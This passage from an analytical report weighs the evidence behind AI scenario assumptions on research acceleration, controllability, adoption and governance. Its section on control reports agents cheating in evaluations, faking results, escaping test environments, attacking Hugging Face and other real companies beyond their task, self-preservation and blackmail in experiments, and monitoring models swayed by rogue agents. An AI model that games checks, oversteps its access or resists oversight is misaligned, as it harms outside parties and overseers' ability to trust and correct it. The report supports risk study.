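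The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes findings that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That drop fits Naam's view that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR acknowledges that the company's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

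METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI, though this is the least secure number in the assessment. If that share is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level on the 1.9 figure, or about 1.3 times on the 1.4 figure. Even with training compute ruled out, companies can also speed up progress by spending more on staff, data and experiments. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

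Even if AI did double the pace, this would not show that k exceeds b. Giving researchers a powerful new tool adds a burst of research input and speeds up progress, but if k is below b, the pace then gradually falls unless more input follows. One comparison between two periods cannot distinguish a burst from a self-sustaining process, because observers would need to see the pace keep rising as AI improves. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

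The finding is easier to apply to scenarios that use a threshold. METR's central estimate is below CFG's threefold threshold for automated AI R&D, and the top of its range just reaches it. METR's interviews also indicated that AI was mainly assisting researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still small.

### Who measures the automation of research?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A straight line through those two values reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90 percent about a year sooner. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are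 the hardest.

A company's published figures can also lag behind what it knows. Anthropic's recent model documentation put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then at 1.7, both short of a doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's separate review of that report's section on automated R&D (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

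Workers themselves report large gains from AI. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate such estimates had been before.

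Researchers' output is easier to count than its value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. Some METR colleagues disagree, and the inference assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, this means they think agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer is still an opinion, but the question is a better one because it makes people weigh the tool against something they value.

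Outsiders have one measure that does not require a company's records. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already well-optimised NanoGPT record, then calculated the budget up to which each model was better value than human researchers. The Decoder reports that these budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. These are small gains on a small problem, and newer models may do much better. Repeating the test with each new model would give scenario writers a series of results that no AI company controls.

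### Measured, modelled, judged or stipulated?

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The time horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months | Measured on checkable tasks, with some human times estimated; extending it is a judgement |
| Capability has risen faster since reasoning models appeared | Measured; whether the pace is still increasing is judged |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples each year | Modelled, and dependent on the definition of progress |
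| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Measured with the company's own index; AI's share of the cause is judged |
| Feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration | Modelled, with judged exponents |
| Scarce compute will stop the feedback | Modelled, with estimates that point both ways |
| AI R&D counts as automated at a threefold speed-up | Stipulated by CFG |

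## How well supported are assumptions about whether AI can be controlled?

If AI research speeds up, the outcome depends heavily on whether people can control the systems it produces. Scenario writers have less evidence about control than about computing power or speed. Control has no unit of measurement, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common, actionable definition of losing it. California law still lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should report.

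### One axis, three questions

Scenario writers can mean three things by "control": whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, whether people can misuse them, and whether defences keep pace with attacks.

Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic levels describe only how hard alignment is. CFG's parameter for scalable alignment describes whether somebody has found a method that works, which also depends on how much research people have done. If developers skipped a known method to win a race, alignment would still count as solved under CFG's definition, even while misaligned systems spread.

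CFG's second parameter, guardrails against misuse, has a very high threshold for failure. Apart from election interference, the guardrails fail only if misuse kills more than a million people or does over $100 billion of damage, so a country could suffer years of serious attacks while its guardrails still counted as sufficient. The definition refers to guardrails in closed models and biological design tools. It doesn't explain how to score an attack that uses an open-weight model, although CFG expects powerful open models to make large-scale misuse much more likely.

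GO-Science combines all three questions, along with how well people understand a system's reasoning, in its security axis. Its scenario narratives allow a reader to separate them again:

| Scenario | Security score | Do systems act as intended? | Misuse | Do defences keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | Not always, but with little harm | Frequent cyberattacks and disinformation | Generally |
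| Open Frontier | 2 | Progress, but some systems go rogue | Widespread | Generally not |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Generally | Persists | Against most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Generally | Serious incidents persist | Not specified |
| Take-Off | 1 | No; the leading system hides its goals | Safeguards are strong, but terrorists might obtain the technology | Not specified |

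Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4, for different reasons. In Slow Burn, systems still misbehave but defences contain most of the harm. In Transformation Economy, systems mostly behave, and the trouble comes from people who misuse open-weight models. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it redefined security as whether governance can manage risk without constraining competitiveness.

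The three questions affect each other. Rogue systems and criminals can exploit the same weaknesses, so better defences help against both. If alignment is hard, it is harder to build defensive AI that people can trust.

### Which strategy does alignment difficulty favour?

Planners care about alignment difficulty because it changes which strategy looks best. In cooperative development, many companies and countries keep building AI under shared rules and use trustworthy systems to strengthen defences before dangerous ones spread. In strategic advantage, one country or alliance tries to build aligned AI first and keep its lead. In a global moratorium, countries stop developing AI above some level of capability until they know how to continue safely.

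For somebody who thinks all three are feasible and has no other reason to prefer one, the choice depends on alignment difficulty and on how soon AI could replace a human remote worker at any important task:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: present methods suffice | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if very little time is left | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
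| Moderate: methods that are now experimental suffice | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard: only new approaches could work, or none | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is easy and time is short, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, and a country with a secure lead could limit both. If alignment is very hard, winning the race doesn't help, because the winner can't control its own system either. With more than 20 years, researchers can look for new methods, and cooperation leaves the other two strategies available.

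These entries are judgements, not model outputs, and they leave out how hard each strategy would be to carry out. Cooperative development is closest to what governments already do. A moratorium would need the most agreement, and one that slowed only the most careful developers could be worse than none. Pursuing strategic advantage is hard to abandon because rivals respond by racing. Someone unsure about alignment therefore has a good reason to begin with cooperation, unless there would be too little time to switch later.

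Learning how hard alignment is would change the choice in the left two columns but not in the right-hand one, so evidence about alignment matters most to people who expect advanced AI soon.

### What have tests found?

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), loss of control requires that some AI systems have abilities that let them undermine human control, and that they use those abilities, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. In early 2025, researchers had seen only modest progress towards such abilities. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that these abilities had improved in test environments and that experimental evidence of deception was growing.

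It is harder to find out what models would do with these abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have seen in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. It also warns that models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. A model may look worse in a test than it would be in ordinary use because the set-up is artificial, or better because it recognises the test.

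Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some discuss loss of control, but the companies decide what to include. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides an outside check. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi reports that the institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat 7.8 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent. If attempts were independent, Mythos Preview would have a 56 percent chance of attempting to cheat at least once in ten tests, and Sol would have a 74 percent chance. Rates in ordinary work could be quite different.

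In May 2026 METR published a review of risks from AI agents inside four large developers. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

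### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

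Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for METR, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt describes agents working together for days to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. Nobody had asked them to attack an outside company, so this was a failure of alignment, not misuse. It was also a failure of defences at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It did not meet the 2025 safety report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

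OpenAI set the investigation's terms and restricted it to one week, although the agents' activities had gone on for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also used AI models to help analyse the records, and Wijk called those models "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. This is a small but discouraging piece of direct evidence on whether AI can help people supervise AI.

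Anthropic then checked its own tests. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a test environment had open internet access by mistake in 141,006 runs. In three of them, a model broke into a real company's systems. One model recognised that its target was real and stopped, but in the other two cases the model continued. The rate is about one break-in per 47,000 runs, but most runs may never have given the model a chance to break in.

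### Do present failures predict future ones?

Those who find these failures informative can point out that developers were trying to prevent them. The agents' actions were plainly wrong to anyone who read the records, so leading companies failed at the easy version of the problem. Similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests a common cause in how they train models. Training that rewards success can also reward cheating, and a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

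On the other side of the argument, OpenAI gave its agents hacking tasks, reduced their safeguards and did not watch them closely, and developers could change each of these conditions without any advance in alignment. The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, which is very different from seeking power over people. More capable models may also understand better what their developers want, as the Anthropic model that stopped may have done. Above all, people could see these failures. The hardest part of alignment concerns systems whose work people can't judge, and no present incident tests that directly.

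A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose someone gives the optimistic level of alignment difficulty a probability of 30 percent, the intermediate level 50 and the pessimistic level 20. They think an incident like this one had a 40 percent chance of happening by now at the optimistic level and an 80 percent chance at each of the others. After the incident, their probabilities should be:

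| Level | Before | Chance of such an incident | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 40% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 80% | 24% |

The optimistic level becomes less likely, but the intermediate level is still two and a half times as likely as the pessimistic one. If careless testing would have led to such an incident regardless of the level, the chance of the incident would be 80 percent at all three levels, and their probabilities would not change.

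The incident is probably evidence against the most optimistic view, because the same kind of cheating also appears in outside tests and at other companies. It provides little evidence about whether controlling AI is moderately or extremely difficult, which someone choosing between cooperation and a moratorium would most need to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of current AI systems would scale to loss of control.

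The incident weakens CFG's case for discarding futures in which alignment is unsolved but AI R&D isn't automated. Less capable AI may pose less existential danger, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company before anyone had shown that AI R&D had reached CFG's threshold for automation.

### What would count as evidence?

METR wants independent researchers to trace serious failures to their causes, including specific training tasks. Alignment would look easier if removing those causes stopped the failures even in unfamiliar situations and in more capable models. It would look harder if the failures kept returning in new forms, or stopped only when models recognised a test.

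Showing that a model rarely fails requires many test runs. If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a new model fails less often than one in 47,000 runs, they would need about 141,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to similar conditions, and only if the model could not tell that it was in a test.

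Researchers can partly test whether people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves by asking non-experts, with help from AI, to supervise a model in a field where experts can check the results afterwards. If the non-experts kept catching the model's mistakes as its advantage over them grew, this would support the assumption that such oversight is possible, while catching a smaller and smaller share would count against it. The experiment stops working once a model surpasses the experts too, so some uncertainty would remain.

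### How long do misuse safeguards last?

People could still misuse a better-aligned AI, because a system that faithfully follows instructions can follow harmful ones. Developers therefore add safeguards, but users can easily remove them from an open-weight model by training it further. GO-Science cites an estimate that open-weight models match closed ones after about three months. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to a dangerous ability by about the same time. The delay still helps if defenders use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

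People are already misusing AI to carry out attacks. For example, GO-Science cites Anthropic's report of a Chinese espionage campaign that was 80 to 90 percent automated by AI. But known attacks don't show how many other attempts the safeguards stopped.

The evidence on whether defences keep pace with attacks is weaker still. Defences generally keep up in Slow Burn and generally fall behind in Open Frontier, although AI is equally capable in both. The spread of open models makes this difference plausible, but GO-Science cites no measurement of the balance between attack and defence.

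### What kind of support does each assumption have?

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| Some present models break rules to get better results | Measured in tests and incidents; the rate in ordinary use is judged |
| Present failures predict those of more capable systems | Judged |
| Alignment is easy, moderate or very hard | Judged |
| A given difficulty favours a given strategy | Judged |
| Somebody finds a scalable alignment method | Stipulated by CFG |
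| Safeguards on closed models delay wide misuse by about three months | Modelled from the gap between open and closed models |
| Defences keep pace with attacks | Stipulated by GO-Science, differently in each scenario |

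## How well supported are assumptions about how AI is deployed?

AI's effect on jobs, growth and public services depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Scenario writers have to make assumptions about how many people and firms use AI, how deeply they use it, how much they let it do unsupervised, whether it replaces workers, how many companies supply it, and whether outsiders can obtain the best models. There is good data on the number of users, but much less on the rest.

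### How many firms use AI?

Three careful American surveys gave very different answers in late 2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares them for the Federal Reserve:

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | 18 percent of firms use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41 percent of the workforce use generative AI at work |
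| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 78 percent of the workforce are at firms that use AI |

More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most, so counting workers gives a higher figure for AI use than counting firms. Allen thinks this kind of difference probably explains most of the disagreement among estimates.

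Weighting the Census answers by employment doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap with the executives' survey. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the share reporting AI use only from 18 to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. For example, the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, and Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes the differences between firm surveys mostly to measurement.

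Readers can easily lose track of the weighting. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-country project that includes the executives' survey. NBER's summary of the project, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, reports that 78 percent of American businesses use AI, but Allen gives the same figure as a share of workers.

The Census survey is the best source for trends, but its question has changed twice. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, an economic think tank, the share saying yes rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. The bureau then began asking about "any" business function, and the share in November was 17.3 percent. Joining the two series would show AI use rising by 73 percent in two months.

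The other change came on 19 October 2026, when the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" because of an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the next results, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the small fall in yes answers is not evidence that firms are giving up on AI.

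Between these two changes, use grew steadily. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI from December to early May. By October, the share was nearly 25 percent overall and about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. Firms' plans have lately been a good guide to their AI use in the near term. TechInformed reports on a government working paper which found that just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

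No such check exists for 2030. If the growth since December 2025 continued in a straight line, somewhat under 60 percent of American firms would use AI by the end of 2030. An S-shaped curve through the same two points gives about 70 percent. Both projections extrapolate over four years from ten months of data. Only about one in ten of the firms contacted in each round replies, which also weakens the data.

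### How deeply do they use it?

A firm counts as an AI user even if its only use was one employee drafting an advertisement with a chatbot last week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. GO-Science reports that around a quarter of firms in Britain use AI, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it.

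Frequency of use is also modest. According to Allen, 12 percent of American workers used generative AI at work every day in November 2025, and the most common answer among the executives surveyed was up to one hour a week. Even frequent users may not have integrated AI fully into their business. In a survey of small firms, 63 percent of the owners who used AI did so every day (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). Although 86 percent of the firms used AI, only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). All the respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

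Large companies have gone further in deploying AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of the firms surveyed reported any effect on operating profit. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and a firm may invest in agents well before it profits from them.

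Developers can record what users do instead of asking them. GO-Science cites usage data showing that the average ChatGPT user's volume of interactions has doubled, and that 99 percent of the use of Anthropic's models is for computer-based, cognitive tasks. But each developer has data only on its own customers, and conversation logs don't show whether the work was worth doing.

Software offers a rare chance to compare activity with results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each unit of coding activity produced less than half as many releases as before. Testing, review and deciding what to build may now be what limits releases. Some of the extra code may also improve existing products in ways that release counts don't measure. Either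 way, a scenario that assumes the economy grows in proportion to coding activity would overstate growth.

GO-Science's adoption axis allows for most of this. At its lowest score, people use AI regularly, but use is concentrated in certain tasks and sectors and AI's autonomy is tightly limited. This describes 2026 fairly well. At a score of 5, AI is embedded throughout the economy. The number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how far the world has moved from the lowest score towards 5.

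### How much do people let AI do alone?

Estimates of how autonomously AI is used vary with the users studied. GO-Science cites Anthropic's finding that 79 percent of conversations in Claude Code, its programming tool, were automation, meaning that the AI did the task instead of helping a person do it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms using AI relied on it only to assist with tasks. Both can be true, because people choose Claude Code to hand over programming, while the Census data behind the second figure include businesses such as restaurants and law firms. A scenario writer who used the Claude Code figure to predict how AI will be used in all office work would assume that other work is as easy to check as code.

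To track autonomy more widely, the UK AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much they let the AI do. New interfaces for finance increasingly allowed actions such as trading and transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. This is evidence about what developers offer, but an interface that can move money may have very few users, or users who approve every transfer.

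Ordinary small businesses are far behind. The Tribune reports that 18 percent used agentic AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, while 86 percent of AI users relied on standalone chatbots.

### Does AI replace workers?

So far, only 2 percent of firms have reported AI-related job cuts to the Census Bureau. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners, 84 percent of those who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6 percent had cut staff and 5 percent had added positions.

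These figures may not predict what deeper use will bring. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in their operations to accommodate it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those differences, they found no significant link between workers' own use of AI for tasks and job cuts. The result is a correlation, which could arise because struggling firms both automate and shrink. But if it holds up, today's low figure partly reflects shallow use.

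Firms can also reduce their workforce without dismissing anyone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms decided against hiring somebody because of AI roughly four times as often as they dismissed somebody because of it. This hurts people looking for a first job, whom firms do not count as redundancies.

An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers, though it otherwise reports no widespread displacement. The gap is large, but its cause is disputed. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology also hurt many of the same applicants. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to administrative records and found no significant effect of chatbots on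 earnings or hours. However, their data end too early to cover capable AI agents, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. GO-Science reviewed the evidence on hiring and judged that robust proof of causation was limited, which still seems right.

Even a good estimate of how much work AI can do would not settle what happens to jobs, because cheaper work can attract more customers. Suppose AI makes each worker p times as productive, prices fall in proportion, and each 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about ε percent. Employment then changes by a factor of

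p^(ε−1).

If productivity doubles, employment falls by 29 percent when ε is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5. The same technology could therefore produce the labour market of Augmented Growth or one closer to that of Transformation Economy. The formula no longer applies once AI can do the whole job, because machines then do the work that extra demand creates. GO-Science describes these opposing forces but does not estimate them. It also gives no source for its assumption, in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, that only half of displaced workers find new jobs.

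### How concentrated are the suppliers?

A handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones build the leading models. GO-Science's scenarios for 2030 range from two American companies with nearly the whole market to many competitors in several countries. GO-Science cites no current market shares for models, so readers can't tell where in that range the world is now.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000, and one split equally among five scores 2,000. US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so even five AI developers with equal shares would form a highly concentrated market. They might still compete fiercely, as GO-Science says the leading developers do now.

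Concentration also varies along the supply chain. GO-Science puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use, at 92 percent, though this excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Further down the chain, GO-Science expects many capabilities less advanced than the frontier to become commodities. In 2030, for example, a hospital may have dozens of suppliers to choose from for software that summarises notes, while a laboratory that wants the best research agent may have two.

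### How far behind are open-weight models?

The three-month lag that GO-Science cites for open-weight models is Epoch AI's estimate. In late 2024, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about a year. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, which may account for some of the apparent narrowing.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability unless the pace of progress is known. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a model three months behind handles tasks about three-quarters as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the model handles tasks a little over half as long. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models trail by 18 months, so the leader would handle tasks about six times as long as theirs at the slower pace and 32 times as long at the faster one.

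GO-Science points out that a three-month lag hardly matters to a business choosing a tool. It could matter a lot to rival developers or armies. The estimate compares only released models, but companies also use models they haven't released, like the internal one behind the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer keeps a model to itself for four months before release, an open-weight model released three months after that is seven months behind the real frontier. Outsiders rarely know how long the private period lasts. In Take-Off, the public gets systems around six months behind the best, and notable developers have stopped publishing weights.

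### Will AI spread over years or decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, their adoption by individuals, and the reorganisation of firms, laws and habits around them. Faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. In medicine and other high-stakes work, people adopt new systems slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators require evidence. Much of what developers need to know about an organisation is unwritten, so they have to learn it by deploying on a small scale first. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect economic transformation to take decades. They also deny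 that generative AI has spread unusually fast, because early surveys that found many users also implied that AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

People who expect fast diffusion reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could install itself. An agent that reads a firm's files, asks colleagues questions and learns on the job would be more like a new employee than a new machine, and firms already know how to take on employees. If existing firms hesitate, new ones can replace them. GO-Science relies on this mechanism in its high-adoption scenarios, where AI costs far less than staff and some firms accept legal risks to adopt early.

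Replacement by competitors can still take years. Suppose firms built around AI have 5 percent of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to other firms' sales grows by 50 percent each year. They would reach half the market after about seven years. For them to reach half by the end of 2030, starting now, the ratio would have to double every year.

Others think the speed of diffusion through the economy matters less than either side supposes. In *AI 2027*, the most important user of AI is the company that builds it. An AI laboratory has expert staff, few regulators to satisfy and a strong motive to automate its own research, so it could develop far more powerful systems while hospitals and insurers were still running trials. This argument is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of hospitals, but it depends on AI research speeding up. METR found that AI at Anthropic was mainly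 assisting researchers.

Some observations over the next few years would help to decide between slow and fast diffusion:

| What to watch | If institutions set the pace | If capable agents remove the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new ability's release to routine use in ordinary firms | Stays at many years | Shrinks with each generation of models |
| Use of autonomous agents in medicine and law, compared with software | Stays far behind | Catches up as reliability improves |
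| Market share of firms built around AI | Grows slowly, because they face the same customers and rules | Grows fast enough to displace established firms |
| Releases and sales of software, compared with coding activity | Keep lagging | Catch up |

If AI research sped up for a sustained period while all four of these indicators barely moved, that would be strong evidence for the view that laboratories matter most.

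The 2026 surveys fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better, but they are a weak test of the alternative, which is about AI that can install itself rather than chatbots. Agents that can finish a week's work are only months old. For scenarios that end in 2030, slow and uneven diffusion is the safer assumption about the ordinary economy, but it is a much less safe assumption about AI companies.

### Does more capable AI bring more use?

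GO-Science generally assumes that adoption rises with capability, and CFG goes further by treating adoption as a result of its other variables. In GO-Science's five scenarios, adoption is 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or more. Yet GO-Science says high capability could coincide with low adoption, particularly if access is heavily restricted or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persist, and that this could mean fewer job losses.

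Recent history gives the assumption only weak support. Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the leading models of autumn 2026, the length of task AI could complete rose roughly 13-fold, from about three hours to a working week. From November 2025 to October 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose 1.4-fold. Both increased, as GO-Science would expect, but use might have grown almost as much without better models, as firms copied one another. Capability also seems to explain little of the difference in use between firms. A firm with seven employees can buy nearly the same models as one with 700, but the larger firm is about twice as likely to use them.

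GO-Science also lists what its high-adoption scenarios require. Investment in chips must accelerate, training must keep getting more efficient, and AI must become significantly cheaper than employing a person. Firms need strong incentives to adopt AI, regulation and public backlash must not stop them, Britain must keep its access to the models, and organisations and their staff must change how they work. At least four of these seven conditions have little to do with how capable AI is. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be 21 percent. The conditions are linked, so the real chance may well be higher.

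In one possible future of high capability and low adoption, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030. Developers reserve scarce chips for their own research and sell the best systems to a few approved customers at high prices. After some expensive failures, courts hold firms liable for what their agents do, and insurers stop covering unsupervised use. Doctors, lawyers and accountants must sign every output, so checking takes up much of the time that AI saves. Most offices use AI as an assistant, unemployment stays normal and growth is disappointing.

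Such a world would have employment statistics much like Slow Burn's, but it would be more dangerous, because a stolen model could still do great harm and a developer could still lose control of a system that few outsiders had used. A court ruling or a fall in prices might also bring about several years' worth of adoption at once, whereas firms in Slow Burn would have to wait for better models. A government that judged AI's progress by its effect on jobs would struggle to anticipate this.

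The Department of Health and Social Care could have used a scenario of this kind. When it adapted the GO-Science set, it assumed high capability and asked how the health system would deploy AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption. Health care is one of the most likely places for capable AI to go unused, because it has strict rules, anxious patients and serious consequences for mistakes, but the published set contained no scenario in which capable AI goes unused.

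### Grades of support for deployment assumptions

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| About a quarter of American firms use AI | Measured, with a question that has changed twice |
| Most American firms will use AI by 2030 | Judged, by extending ten months of data |
| Most firms use AI in only a few ways | Measured, mainly from firms' own reports |
| People will give AI more autonomy as it improves | Judged; the tools on offer are measured, but their use mostly isn't |
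| AI has reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs | The employment gap is measured; AI's share of the cause is judged |
| Half of displaced workers find new jobs | Stipulated by GO-Science in two scenarios |
| A few companies will still lead in 2030 | Judged |
| Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months | Measured on benchmarks, for released models only |
| AI takes decades, or only years, to transform the economy | Judged, from past technologies or from expected abilities |
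| Higher capability brings higher adoption | Stipulated by GO-Science, with a stated caveat |

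## How well supported are assumptions about governance and rivalry between states?

Regulators and courts can keep capable AI out of hospitals and law firms. Governments can also act much earlier, by deciding who may buy the chips, what developers must check before a release, or whether anyone may train a larger model at all. CFG uses three of its nine core parameters for relations between states: a narrow American lead over China, an escalating rivalry and a binding safety agreement. GO-Science uses a single axis, global cooperation. Neither has a main parameter for domestic law or for the promises companies make about their own conduct. The evidence is easier to judge if governance is split into five parts:

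| Part | What outsiders can observe | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Texts, starting dates, fines | Whether officials would enforce it against a leading company |
| Company commitments | Published policies, announced pauses | Whether a company would keep a promise that cost it its lead |
| Export controls | Rules, indictments, customs records | How many chips get through unnoticed |
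| International agreement | Signed texts, meetings | Whether states would comply in a crisis |
| The US lead over China | Scores of released models, estimates of chip stocks | The gap between unreleased models |

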